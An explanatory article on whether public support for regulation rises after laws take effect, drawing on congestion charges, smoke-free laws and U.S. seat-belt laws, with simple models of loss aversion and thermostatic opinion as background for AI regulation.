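# Does public support for AI regulation grow after it takes effect?

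## What it means for support to grow after a law takes effect

Public support for a law can grow or shrink after the law takes effect. In a number of well-documented cases, most people opposed a measure while politicians were debating it, but a majority backed it a few years after it started. The usual examples are smoking bans, compulsory seat belts and charges for driving into city centres. Other laws lost support after they started, and governments repealed some of them. This matters for AI regulation because few people have lived under the rules legislators are now considering, so the polls legislators consult mostly measure what people expect.

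Politicians want to be re-elected, so how much they favour a policy depends partly on the support they expect for it (van Wee, Annema and van Barneveld, 2023, *Controversial policies*). In April 2024, a Siena poll found 64% of New York City voters against the city's planned congestion charge and 33% in favour, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Tuesday's Headlines* (2024). On 5 June the state's governor put the charge on "indefinite pause". Komanoff (2024), in *A Lesson for NYC's Congestion Pricing Came Last Week From Washington State*, an opinion article in favour of the charge, blames the governor's fear of the political consequences. If support does tend to rise after the start, a politician who gives way at that point is responding to opposition that would probably have eased soon afterwards; otherwise, the politician has judged voters correctly.

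### The stages of a law and the usual path of opinion

"Before" and "after" a law can refer to several different dates. A government proposes a rule, a legislature enacts it, the rule takes effect (it begins to bind people or firms), and at some point an authority first enforces it. Years can separate these steps, and a rule can stop applying and later return. Stockholm's politicians agreed to a congestion charging trial after the 2002 election. The charge first bound drivers in January 2006, the city stopped it before a referendum that September, and it returned in September 2007. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014), a study of how opinion there reversed, gives these dates.

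Transport researchers call people's attitude to a policy "acceptability" before it takes effect and "acceptance" afterwards. Support is the share of respondents who favour the policy.

*The gestation process for road pricing schemes* (Goodwin, 2006) gives the best-known description of how support moves. In Goodwin's account, the general idea of a road charge gets decent support at first, but support falls when the "devil of the detail emerges". Once the scheme is running and delivers more or less what its backers promised, support builds up again, perhaps over many years. Stockholm followed this path closely. Excluding "don't know" answers, support fell from 43% in 2004 to 34% just before the charge began, then rose to 68% in 2011.

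Goodwin drew the curve from general experience of road pricing in Edinburgh, London and elsewhere, so it is a practitioner's sketch and doesn't measure how far support usually falls or how often it recovers. Edinburgh can only have informed the falling part, because its voters rejected the scheme before it started. Manchester's voters did the same, and Streetsblog NYC's *For Politicians, Congestion Pricing Is an Exercise in Delaying Gratification* (2017) places both votes in what Eliasson calls the "valley of political death", when people can clearly picture the toll but can hardly picture the lighter traffic.

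### Why opinion might move

The most common explanation is that people learn the law is better than they expected. Its benefits may be larger, its drawbacks smaller, or fewer people may be worse off. Before Stockholm's trial, people worried about crowded public transport, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, and these mostly did not happen. Van Wee and colleagues add a mechanism they call speculative, that a new policy's drawbacks are often easier to grasp in advance than its benefits, as with the price of a toll compared with better air. If any version of the learning explanation is right, support should rise only where the law works tolerably well and fall where it disappoints.

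Other explanations don't require people to learn anything new about the law. One is status quo bias, a preference for whatever arrangement is already in place because it is in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, showed it in a series of decision experiments and in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes. A preregistered replication, *Revisiting status quo bias*, found strong support for it in three of the four scenarios it repeated. Applied to laws, the bias lowers support for a measure until it takes effect and raises support from some point afterwards, whether the law is good or bad.

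Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, is one possible reason for status quo bias. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) built a theory of choice on it, in which people judge options against a reference point and can reverse their preference when that point changes. Inertia is another possible reason, since it would keep people where they are even if they gave losses no special weight.

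Reactance is the anger and resistance people feel when they see a freedom being taken away. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, treat it as a reaction that fades once a policy is in place. People may also rationalise a restriction, coming to like it because they cannot change it. In the experiments in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, participants viewed a restriction more favourably when it was certain to take effect, and viewed the same restriction less favourably when it was not. If this carries over to real laws, rationalisation should raise support less for a law that opponents have a serious chance of repealing than for one that everybody regards as settled.

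These causes can operate together, and van Wee and colleagues regard them as complementary, but they are worth trying to separate because they lead to different forecasts. The evidence from Sweden leans away from learning. In Stockholm, support rose even among residents who said the charge had no effect on congestion. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014) used a two-wave postal survey in Gothenburg to estimate how much each cause contributed to the change. They concluded that status quo bias was the main cause and attributed none of the change to benefits being larger than people had expected.

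Once in force, a law can change organised interests as well as opinions, and both later determine whether it is kept, changed or repealed. All such effects are called policy feedback. Stockholm's conservative and liberal parties, for example, had opposed the city's congestion charge, but after they won power the revenue helped pay for a road bypass they wanted, and by 2013 they were planning to raise the charge.

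### A worked example of loss aversion

Suppose a city plans a charge that will cost one resident 10 a day but bring quicker journeys and cleaner air, which the resident values at *b* a day. A resident who weighed gains and losses equally would support the charge whenever *b* exceeded 10, and would take the same view before and after it started.

If losses count double, the charge of 10 feels like 20 before it starts, while the benefit *b* is a gain and counts at face value. The resident supports the charge only if *b* exceeds 20. Once the charge is the normal state of affairs, abolishing it would bring a gain of 10 and the loss of the benefit, which now feels like 2*b*. The resident opposes abolition if 2*b* exceeds 10, that is, if *b* exceeds 5. If *b* is between 5 and 20, the resident opposes the charge before it starts and wants to keep it afterward, although nothing about the charge or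 its effects has changed.

| Benefit to the resident per day | Before the charge starts | Once it is the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | opposes it | wants to abolish it |
| 8 | opposes it | wants to keep it |
| 15 | opposes it | wants to keep it |
| 25 | backs it | wants to keep it |

In a city of these four residents, support rises from 25% to 75%. The resident with a benefit of 3 never supports the charge, and a city of such people would stay opposed however long it lasted. Support depends on the benefit residents perceive. Someone who expected a benefit of 25 but sees only 4 after a year goes from supporting the charge to wanting it removed.

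Alesina and Passarelli (2019), in *Loss Aversion in Politics*, put the same idea into a formal model of elections. A voter's satisfaction with a policy is its benefit minus its cost, minus λ times whatever the voter loses compared with the status quo. The loss is the extra cost when the level of a policy rises, and the forgone benefit when it falls. When λ = 1, losses count double, which is close to what laboratory experiments find for money. They derive a "political endowment effect", in which a new policy passes with only a bare majority, but once it is the status quo, more than a bare majority does not want to reverse it.

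The arithmetic assumes, for simplicity, that λ is the same for everyone and for both costs and benefits. If people feel the loss of money strongly and the loss of clean air only slightly, the range shrinks. If a lost benefit counts 1.2 times instead of twice, the resident opposes abolition only when *b* exceeds about 8.3. The model also doesn't specify how long a new policy takes to become the reference point, since it defines a period as however long that takes. Nor does it explain the fall in Goodwin's curve between the first idea and the start.

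Their leading example is the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law known as Obamacare. Many polls found more opponents than supporters when Congress approved it in 2010, but in January 2017 a majority viewed it favourably for the first time. They suggest that Americans may have got used to the law. The change in party control could also explain the rise, because a president who had promised repeal took office that month, and public demand for government programmes tends to move against the party in the White House.

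### Support for a law and the wish for more regulation

Political scientists have repeatedly found that when governments do more of something, public demand for still more of it falls, which seems at first to contradict the discussion so far. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien 1995) compares the public to a thermostat, whose signal for heat weakens as a cold room approaches the temperature people want.

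The equation is short. Let P* be the level of policy the public prefers and P the level it currently has. The relative preference R, meaning whether people want more or less than there is now, is the difference:

R = P* − P

Most survey questions measure R. The standard American question asks whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on an area such as welfare or defence, and researchers subtract the "too much" share from the "too little" share. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) notes that surveys almost never ask for P* itself.

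Suppose the strictness of an industry's regulation is measured from 0 to 10. The public wants 7 and the actual level is 2, so R, the gap between them, is 5, and a large share of respondents ask for more regulation. A new law raises the actual level to 5. R drops to 2, and fewer people say they want more. Now suppose living under the law also raises the public's preferred level to 8. R is then 3, still well below where it began. Support for the new law has grown and the public wants stricter regulation than before, but a newspaper that polls only on "more or less regulation" will report that demand for regulation has fallen.

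A decline in the share of people wanting more regulation is not, by itself, a sign that they regret the new law. It would be a sign of regret if R had turned negative, because the law would then have gone further than the public wanted. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask people both whether to keep the law and whether there should be more or less regulation.

The thermostatic model has generally held up, but not everywhere. Wlezien tested it on American defence spending and five areas of social spending. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien extended the test to nineteen policy areas in the United States, Britain and Canada and found the pattern, though its strength varied by area and country. Van Hauwaert and colleagues studied American social spending from 1973 to 2019 and found that people reacted more to the overall total than to spending on each programme. All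 of this work concerns budgets, which can be measured in dollars or pounds every year. Nobody has a comparable unit for regulation, so the model can only be applied to AI rules by analogy.

The thermostat and loss aversion also differ in timing. Soroka and Wlezien find that television and newspaper coverage gives the public a good signal of where policy is heading, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022). People can therefore adjust their relative preference when the news reports a new law, well before it takes effect, but they can only start getting used to it once it does.

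### What good evidence needs

Surveys taken before and after a law takes effect will show whether support rose, provided they ask the same question. Wording matters a good deal on unfamiliar subjects. Eliasson argues that people without a settled view borrow one from something similar, so "road toll" brings up their feelings about taxes and "environmental charge" their feelings about the environment. The result also depends on how "don't know" answers are counted. In Stockholm's December 2007 survey, 52% of all respondents said they would vote for the congestion charge, or 65% of those who gave an opinion. The date of the first survey can change the result just as much, because any later recovery looks larger if that survey was taken when support was at its lowest than if it was taken when the idea was new. Van Wee and colleagues therefore call for several measurements before and after the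 law takes effect.

Asking people afterwards whether they have changed their minds is a poor substitute for surveying them before and after a law takes effect, because they seem to forget their earlier opinions. In 2006, 29% of Stockholm respondents said they had become more positive about the congestion charge during that year. When surveyors asked the same question about 2006 a year later, the figure was 13%.

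A panel surveys the same people more than once, so it can show who changed their views without relying on their memory. *The Gothenburg congestion charge scheme* (2016) used a panel of 3,500 car owners, surveyed before the charge and again a year later. Some people drop out of panels, however, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. A repeated cross-section avoids this problem by surveying a fresh sample each time, but a change in who is sampled can then look like a change in opinion. Eliasson's six surveys were repeated cross-sections that covered the whole county in some years and only the city in others. The city was consistently about 3 percentage points more favourable, which is too small a difference to explain a rise of more than 30.

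Neither design rules out the possibility that opinion would have changed anyway, for example because of a change of government or growing concern about the environment. To test for that, researchers need a comparison group that lived through the same years without the law. Hess and Börjesson (2016) used data from four European cities, two with congestion charges and two without. Residents of Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, held views much like those of Stockholmers before their trial. That fits the idea that experience with the charge changed opinion in Stockholm, but most of the comparison relies on surveys taken at a single point in time, and cities that adopt a charge may differ from cities that don't in ways surveys don't measure.

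The hardest problem is that before-and-after studies leave out laws that never took effect. Van Wee and colleagues searched the academic literature on controversial transport policies and found eight studies of support before and after road pricing, and one of a lower speed limit in Edinburgh. Support rose in all nine, though they note that falls cannot be excluded. The schemes in those studies had all started, and most had lasted long enough for someone to survey the public again. Voters in Edinburgh and Manchester rejected road pricing, so no one can know what they would have thought of it a year after it began.

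## Smoke-free laws

A smoke-free law bans smoking in shared indoor places, such as offices, restaurants and bars. Ireland introduced the first nationwide smoke-free law for workplaces, including pubs, on 29 March 2004. It had few exemptions and did not let pub landlords set aside a smoking room. By May 2006, Norway, New Zealand, Uruguay, Bhutan, Scotland and several American states had passed or introduced laws about as strict.

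Opponents everywhere raised much the same objections. They called the bans an attack on civil liberties and predicted disaster for pubs and restaurants, as the economist Renaud Foucart recalls in *What Ireland's smoking ban 20 years ago can teach us* (2024). In Britain, most of the resistance came from pro-smoking pressure groups and publicans, according to *Smoking ban in the United Kingdom* (2019), a case study by the Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that analyses government policy. Publicans who made their money from drink rather than food worried most.

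### The Irish panel

The most careful study of the Irish law followed smokers, the group it restricted most. In *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places*, Fong, Hyland and colleagues (2006) interviewed 1,071 Irish smokers by telephone in December 2003 and January 2004, about three months before the law took effect, and reached 769 of them again a year later. For comparison, they interviewed 608 smokers in the United Kingdom, which did not yet have such a law, and reached 416 again. The people who dropped out were younger on average than those who stayed (36 against 42), but smoked about as much and were about as likely to intend to quit.

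For each of ten kinds of place, the interviewers asked whether smoking should be allowed in all indoor areas, in some, or not at all. Only "not at all" counted as support for a total ban. They also asked whether anyone had been smoking there the last time the respondent visited or, for workplaces, in the past month.

| Irish smokers | Support for a total ban, before | After | Saw smoking there, before | After |
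|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 43% | 67% | 62% | 14% |
| Restaurants | 45% | 77% | 85% | 3% |
| Bars and pubs | 13% | 46% | 98% | 5% |

The standard error on each of these figures is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain rises of 24 to 33 points. Fong and colleagues compared Ireland with Britain on seven kinds of venue, adjusting for age, income, how heavily people smoked and other factors. Support rose more in Ireland in all seven, so a general drift against smoking, which would have affected Britain too, can't explain the whole rise. British smokers had presumably heard about the Irish law, and their own government was considering one. If that raised their support, the comparison understates the law's effect.

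Irish smokers' support for the ban varied widely with the question asked. After the law, 46% said there should be no smoking at all in pubs when the possible answers included "some indoor areas". Asked whether they supported or opposed the total ban in pubs, 64% supported it, compared with 25% of smokers in Britain, which had no such ban. And 83% of Irish smokers said the bans in pubs and other places had been a good or very good thing. More than a third of the panel must therefore have approved of the bans while still preferring that pubs keep a place to smoke. Only the first question was also asked before the law, when 13% chose no smoking at all, so it is the only one that measures a change.

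Support rose even though the law was a burden for many smokers. After it took effect, 41% of Irish smokers said they went to pubs less often than a year earlier, against 21% in Britain, and 35% of those still smoking said they avoided pubs because of the law. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that smokers came to support the ban because it turned out to be painless. The rise in support fits better with status quo bias, or with a pattern from social psychology that Fong and colleagues mention, in which people who have to change their behaviour often change their attitudes to match.

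The panel's first interviews took place shortly before the law took effect, when support would be near its lowest on Goodwin's curve, so part of the rise may be a recovery from a temporary dip. Some of the 769 had quit by the second interview, and quitting may have changed their view. The study also didn't cover non-smokers, who outnumbered smokers in Ireland by more than three to one, or the period after the first year.

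*Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* reports surveys taken before the law, one year after it and five years after it. Support for smoke-free workplaces rose from 42% to 54% to 69% among smokers, and from 53% to 62% to 73% among non-smokers, so it kept growing after the first year in both groups. These figures include no comparison country, however, and a general trend could explain a good part of the growth over five years.

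### American states with and without laws

Some U.S. states passed smoke-free laws years before others, which allows a comparison on a much larger scale. *Population Support Before and After the Implementation of Smoke-Free Laws* (Nagelhout, Wolfson and colleagues, 2015) used the tobacco questions in the Current Population Survey, a large government survey representative of American adults, from 1992 to 2007. Between 2002 and 2007, comprehensive laws took effect for workplaces in 14 states, for restaurants in 17 and for bars in 13. The study compared trends in support between those states and states that acted later or not at all.

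After 2002, support for smoke-free restaurants and bars grew faster in the states with new laws than in other states. Support for smoke-free workplaces started no higher in those states and grew at the same rate as elsewhere. This may be because many employers had already stopped people smoking at their desks, as British employers did during the 1980s and 1990s, so a workplace law changed people's daily lives much less than a law on bars did.

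The laws may not have caused the faster growth in support for smoke-free restaurants and bars. Support was already higher before 2002 in the states that later passed laws, and Nagelhout and colleagues say that higher support may have led to the laws as well as resulted from them. Politicians also find it easier to act in states where opinion is changing quickly.

Support was rising nationally before most of these laws took effect. In the 1998-99 round of the survey, 29.8% of adults said bars should be smoke-free, 51.9% said so of restaurants and 68.2% of indoor workplaces, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Table 3. 1998-1999 Tobacco Use Supplement, Current Population Survey (TUS-CPS)*. Three years later the figures were 33.9%, 57.5% and 74.3%, according to *Table 3. 2001-2002 Tobacco Use Supplement to the Current Population Survey (TUS-CPS)*. Support therefore rose four to six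 points while most of the country had no new law. However, the polling company Gallup reported in July 2003 that support for bans had grown through the 1990s but had levelled off since 2000. If Gallup was right, the earlier trend had ended by the time the new laws arrived, so it explains less of the growth that followed.

In New York, support for the state's smoke-free law rose from 64% in 2003, shortly before it took effect, to 80% afterwards, according to *Smoke-Free Policies Receive High Levels of Public Support and Compliance* (2008) from the CDC, the US public health agency. Some of that 16-point rise would probably have happened without the law, so single-state figures can overstate a law's effect on support.

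In New Zealand, support for smoke-free pubs and bars was already rising before the law took effect, and it rose faster around the time the law did. *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand* reports surveys of 750 people in which support almost doubled between 2001 and 2005. It was 56% in November 2004, before the law took effect, and 69% in April 2005, after it had. Support must have been under 40% in 2001, so more than half of the rise came before the law. But the last 13 points took only five months. Among smokers, support rose from 22% to 42% in the same five months, which is far too fast to be explained by a slow change in attitudes to smoking.

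### From a third to 82% in Britain

The most often quoted figures come from Britain. Foucart reports that about one in three British adults backed a complete smoking ban in pubs in 2005, and that by 2014, 82% wanted to keep the ban. The bans took effect in Scotland in March 2006, in Wales and Northern Ireland in April 2007, and in England on 1 July 2007. The two figures suggest that almost half the country changed its mind after living under the law.

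Most of the change in public support for England's smoke-free law came before it took effect. YouGov surveys adults in England yearly for Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a campaign group that presses for tougher tobacco laws. ASH's *Fifteen smokefree years* (2022) reports that 78% supported the law when it was introduced in 2007, 14% opposed it and the rest answered "don't know". Support was 83% in 2017, the last time YouGov asked, five points higher than in 2007.

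Some of the earlier jump comes from differences between the questions. The 2005 figure concerns a full ban in pubs, the most disputed part of the plan, whereas the 2007 question covered a law that also applied to offices and shops. A MORI poll in 2004 had already found 54% in favour of a smoking ban, according to the Centre for Public Impact, about 20 points above the 2005 figure for pubs. The rest of the jump may be real. After MPs voted for the ban in February 2006, people in England knew it was coming and could see Scotland managing with its own ban. Rationalisation would predict a rise in support under those conditions. But pollsters did not ask the same question often enough between 2005 and 2007 to show when opinion moved.

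ASH wants more tobacco regulation and has an interest in showing that it is popular. But YouGov ran the surveys, weighted the results to match the adult population, and used large samples (10,883 people in 2022). The numbers are therefore probably sound, though ASH's explanations of them need more checking.

### Fewer smokers, publicity and compliance

A smoking ban could become more popular without anyone changing their mind if the share of smokers fell, because smokers like it less. ASH attributes the five-point rise in England mainly to smokers themselves, whose support went from 40% to 55%, but a rough calculation suggests that the fall in smoking contributed slightly more. Smoking in the UK fell from 22% of people in 2006 to under 15% in 2019, according to the Centre for Public Impact. If 22% of adults in England smoked in 2007 and 16% in 2017, the survey figures imply that between 88%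 and 89% of non-smokers backed the law in both years. The fall in smoking alone would then have raised total support by about three points, and smokers' change of mind by a little over two.

Changes in the number of smokers can matter when the rise in support is small, but they can't explain the large rises. Fong and colleagues interviewed the same people twice, and support among New Zealand smokers doubled within five months. The laws also didn't produce a lasting drop in smoking large enough to matter. In Scotland, smoking fell by 1.7 percentage points around the time of the ban and then returned to its earlier trend, according to *Impact of Scottish Smoke-Free Legislation on Smoking Quit Attempts and Prevalence*. People who were already planning to quit seem to have done so sooner because the law was coming.

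Publicity may also affect support, since governments advertise new laws and newspapers debate them. The Dutch ban on smoking in bars and restaurants, which took effect in July 2008, offers a test because support was low beforehand and stayed low. Nagelhout, van den Putte and colleagues (2012), in *The influence of newspaper coverage and a media campaign on smokers' support*, coded 1,041 articles from six Dutch newspapers and matched them to the reading habits of 677 smokers surveyed before and after the ban. Of the articles, 57% were negative about the ban and 29% were positive. Economic effects were mentioned in 59% and health in 22%.

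Smokers who were exposed to more of this coverage became slightly less favourable to the ban. The articles' slant made no measurable difference overall, although positive coverage raised support more among better-educated smokers. The government's campaign had no effect on support either, despite nearly three times the usual weight of television advertising. It told people only the ban's start date, and its television advert showed a man dressed as a giant cigarette being thrown out into the street. A campaign about health might have done better. On this evidence, though, publicity changes opinion only slightly and could not have produced a rise like Ireland's.

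Unlike the Irish ban, the Dutch ban was visibly failing. A small minority of bars refused to comply and got a great deal of attention. After bar owners sued, the rules stopped applying to bars without staff in July 2009. The Supreme Court restored them in February 2010, a new government exempted small bars without staff that November, and the full ban returned only in October 2014. *Social Acceptance of Smoking Restrictions During 10 Years of Policy Implementation* (Hummel, Willemsen and colleagues, 2017) tracked opinion from 2005 to 2014 with a survey of about 18,000 people a year. Respondents rated how acceptable smoking was in different places on a scale from one to five.

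Public acceptance of smoking fell most in restaurants, where the rules stayed in place. It fell much less in bars, and the gap widened over the decade. Hummel and colleagues think repeated changes in the law are the likely reason. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the survey changed its method in 2009 and people may simply feel that smoking belongs in bars more than in restaurants. Smoking on café terraces also became less acceptable, although the law still allowed it there, so part of the shift had nothing to do with the bans.

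Compliance in Ireland and England was close to complete. In Ireland, 94% of smokers said their local pubs enforced the law "totally", and in England, 98.2% of the premises inspected in the first 18 months were complying. Foucart explains why this might matter using game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose. Smoky pubs and smoke-free pubs can both be stable, because people do what they see others doing and come to think of it as normal. A law can move people from one to the other, but only if nearly everyone complies. Otherwise, smoking in pubs remains the norm despite the ban.

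The Dutch case fits learning and rationalisation equally well, since the ban visibly wasn't working and courts and ministers kept reopening it.

Support grew less consistently after bans on smoking outdoors and in semi-private places, which came later and had less to change. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places*, a systematic review, found 12 studies that measured support before and after bans in places such as playgrounds, university campuses and hospital grounds. Support rose in six studies and showed no significant change in the other six, in two of which it dropped at first and then recovered. Only one of the 12 studies had a comparison site, and in that study support rose on a university campus that adopted a ban but not on a campus without one.

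Studies with a comparison group still find that smoke-free laws increased support for smoking bans in bars and restaurants. The effect looks largest among smokers, whose support had the most room to grow, and is absent for American workplaces. The reported rises in support in countries without a comparison group include a trend that was already under way. In England, the existing trend and the run-up to the law account for most of the change.

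### Later British tobacco measures

Since the 2007 ban, the government has raised the age for buying tobacco, put picture warnings on packs and ended sales from vending machines. YouGov, for ASH, tracked opinion on three further measures from years before each took effect until some time after. The figures are percentages of all adults surveyed in England.

| Measure | Early support | When fully in effect | Latest figure |
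|---|---|---|---|
| Removing tobacco from display in shops | just over 50% (2007) | 69% (2015) | 73% (2019) |
| No smoking in cars carrying children | 77% (2008) | 85% (2015) | 89% (2017) |
| Plain packaging | 42% (2007) | 58% (2016) | 62% (2019) |

Support for all three measures rose after they took effect, but it had been rising at much the same pace beforehand, by roughly one or two points a year. Any extra increase caused by the measures taking effect was too small to see here. All three already had majority support when they started, so they don't show what happens when a government goes ahead with a measure that most people oppose.

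The same surveys measured relative preference by asking whether the government was doing too much or not enough to limit smoking, and the answers moved in the opposite direction from what the thermostatic model predicts. Between 2009 and 2022 the government did much more to limit smoking, yet the share of adults who thought it was not doing enough rose from 29% to 46%, and the share who thought it was doing too much fell from 20% to 6%. In the model's terms, the level of regulation people preferred rose faster than the level they had. Among smokers, the share saying "too much" fell from 51% to 18%. Quitting is unlikely to explain that drop, because the people who quit were probably the ones who minded the rules least, so the remaining smokers should have been more hostile to the rules.

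ASH concludes that every measure since 2007 has increased public support for doing more. The surveys cannot show that, because they include no similar population without the measures. Growing dislike of smoking could have led to both the laws and the demand for more.

The next step is a ban on selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, which would raise the legal age by a year every year. The government introduced it to Parliament in November 2024 as part of the Tobacco and Vapes Bill. Shops already can't sell tobacco to under-18s, so the ban can't affect anyone until January 2027, when the oldest people it covers turn 18. *'Stopping the start'* surveyed people in England, Scotland and Wales about a ban of this kind each year from 2021 to 2023, which gives researchers a baseline from well before then.

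## Seat-belt laws

Some early American seat-belt rules ended before people had time to accept them. Congress abolished the first about fourteen months after it took effect. In November 1986, voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed belt laws that were less than two years old.

Federal rules had required belts in every new car since 1968, but most people didn't wear them. In cars from model years 1968 to 1971, 9% to 16% of drivers wore only the lap belt and 1% to 6% wore both the lap and shoulder belts, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review that Congress requested.

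### The car that would not start

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with air bags. Air bags were delayed, so the agency looked for a stopgap. From January 1972, most carmakers fitted a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in the front was unbelted. Drivers defeated it by fastening the belt behind them or knotting it. NHTSA then required an interlock in new cars from 15 August 1973, which in practice meant the 1974 models. The engine would start only if the driver was seated and the front belts were latched or pulled out more than four inches.

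NHTSA counted belt use in 19 cities and found that about 67% of people in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models that had only the buzzer. Belt use then declined because many owners disconnected the interlock or found a way around it.

NHTSA had some warning of this. It had paid for one trial beforehand, in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock, about half of trips with a reminder and 23% of trips with neither. The difference between the interlock and the reminders was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

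Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw says that Congress received more letters about the seat-belt interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's removal of the Watergate prosecutor (quoted in Roos, 2020, *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*). The House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, which Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* attributed to the volume and vehemence of the mail. The final act, of 27 October 1974, banned the interlock and any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The Department of Transportation accepted it as "the most favorable compromise that was attainable", according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974). The ban was not amended until 2012, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

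Letters show how strongly some people feel but are a poor guide to how many feel that way. Nobody seems to have surveyed the same drivers before and after they bought a car with an interlock, but polls from the time show no sign that opposition was softening. FEE's *The Fraud of Seat-Belt Laws* (2002), an article hostile to belt laws, cites Gallup polls in which 71% of Americans opposed a $25 fine for not wearing a belt in 1973 and 78% opposed it in 1977. In a 1978 survey that the Transportation Research Board cites, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over any policy that forced people to buckle up.

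The interlock did not become the status quo because it had little time to do so and few people lived with it. Only people who bought a new car in those fourteen months had one, and everyone else only heard complaints. It was also unusually intrusive. Drivers can forget about a law between police checks, but they had to deal with the interlock every time they wanted to start the car. Owners who disconnected it never got used to wearing a belt, so they had no experience that might have changed their minds.

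### New York

After 1974 NHTSA went back to automatic protection, and the argument over it lasted into the 1980s. In 1984 the Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic belts. They could avoid this if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the country's population had passed belt laws that met federal criteria. Carmakers set up a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, and pressed state legislatures to pass belt laws. These laws therefore had rich, well-organised supporters, which the interlock had lacked.

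New York passed the first U.S. law requiring seat-belt use in the early summer of 1984. The law took effect on 1 December, and after a month of warnings the police began to enforce it on 1 January 1985. They could stop a driver solely for not wearing a seat belt, and the maximum fine was $50. Vincent Graber, the state assemblyman who sponsored the law, told the Los Angeles Times (*"It's the Law"*) that he had received about 2,000 critical letters, some calling him a Nazi, and a bomb threat scribbled in crayon.

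Most drivers agreed with Graber. *Evaluation of New York State's Mandatory Occupant Restraint Law* (Rood and Kraichy, 1985) reports telephone surveys of separate samples of 1,000 licensed drivers in October 1984, before the law took effect, and in March and September 1985. The support figures below include undecided drivers in the total. The last row comes from roadside counts in a 1987 report of the same title by Rood, Kraichy and McCartt.

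| | October 1984 | March 1985 | September 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour of the law | 64% | 65% | 71% |
| Against | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Undecided | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| Expected or saw strict enforcement | 40% | 27% | 23% |
| Front-seat belt use, by observation | 16% | 57% (April) | 46% |

Excluding undecided respondents, support was 72% before the law took effect, still 72% three months after, and 79% nine months after. The change was mostly in the strongest opinions, with "very much in favor" rising from 41% to 49% and "very much against" falling from 14% to 9%. Opponents' main argument was freedom of choice, both before and after the law.

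Belt use fell eleven points between April and September, while support rose six. Rood and Kraichy attribute the drop to less publicity and drivers' belief that they were unlikely to be caught. Police had not eased enforcement. Courts recorded more than 30,000 convictions in 1985, spread fairly evenly over the year. But 90% of the fines were $25 or less, and drivers seem to have noticed that the law was milder than they had feared.

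That offers one explanation for the growth in support, since people like a rule more easily when it asks less of them. Another explanation is that drivers who had started wearing belts because of the law came to think it was a good idea. In March, half of those who wore a belt always or most of the time said they did so because of the law, and 39% said they did so for safety. By September, 36% cited the law and 52% cited safety. Reluctant wearers giving up their belts can't fully explain this shift, because the number of regular wearers barely fell, from 842 to 815, while the number citing safety rose by about a hundred. Some people must have changed their reason, which fits the idea that attitudes follow behaviour, as Fong and colleagues suggested for Irish smokers.

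Drivers may also have learned that the law worked. Rood and colleagues estimated that it prevented 220 deaths in 1985, about 18% of the number expected without it.

The New York surveys have no comparison state, so a national shift in opinion about belts could account for the six points. The first survey also came months after the law had passed, when 90% of drivers already knew about it, so it can't show what people thought when belt laws were only an idea. The surveys do show that a law can start with majority support even while it draws hate mail and threats against its sponsor, so the letters that ended the interlock requirement may not have reflected majority opinion.

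### How Massachusetts repealed its law

The Massachusetts law, which took effect on 1 January 1986, was milder than New York's. The fine was $15, and police could impose it only if they had already stopped the driver for something else (secondary enforcement). In New York, police can stop a driver just for an unfastened belt (primary enforcement). Driving unbelted did not raise a Massachusetts driver's car insurance premium.

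Mental Floss's *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts's Seat Belt Law* describes how quickly opponents of the law organised. Jerry Williams, who hosted an afternoon talk show on a Boston radio station, attacked the law from the day it took effect. He wore a seat belt but objected to being made to. The station added a fifth hour to his show to fit in the callers. By 7 January about a thousand volunteers were collecting signatures for a referendum. Nine days later, when the law was barely two weeks old, they handed in more than 56,000. About 44,000 were valid, and they needed 30,754 to put the law to a vote.

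The law's supporters, whose backers included carmakers, had more money than its opponents. They spent as much as $400,000 on advertising and publicity and recruited crash survivors and the hockey star Bobby Orr. In September, a state-sponsored study reported that deaths had fallen 8% and serious injuries 23% since the law began. Fewer than 40% of residents were wearing belts.

*Repeal of the Massachusetts seat belt law* (Hingson, Levenson and colleagues, 1988) reports an anonymous survey of 1,046 adults, reached at randomly chosen telephone numbers in the summer of 1986, in which 61% said they would vote to keep the law. Voters repealed it on 4 November, with 46.3% voting to keep it, according to the certified count in Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Question 5, Mandatory Seat Belt Usage Referendum (1986)*.

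After their survey mispredicted the vote, Hingson and colleagues contacted the same people again and reached 80% of them. Those who had supported the law in the summer were as likely to have voted as those who had opposed it, so uneven turnout did not explain the error. However, 15% of the supporters had switched and voted for repeal, while only 4% of the opponents had switched and voted to keep the law. In an earlier report on the survey, Hingson, Levenson and Heeren (1987) found that people who had been undecided in the summer were also much more likely to vote against the law. The researchers also approached 167 households that had refused to take part in the first survey, and these too leaned towards repeal.

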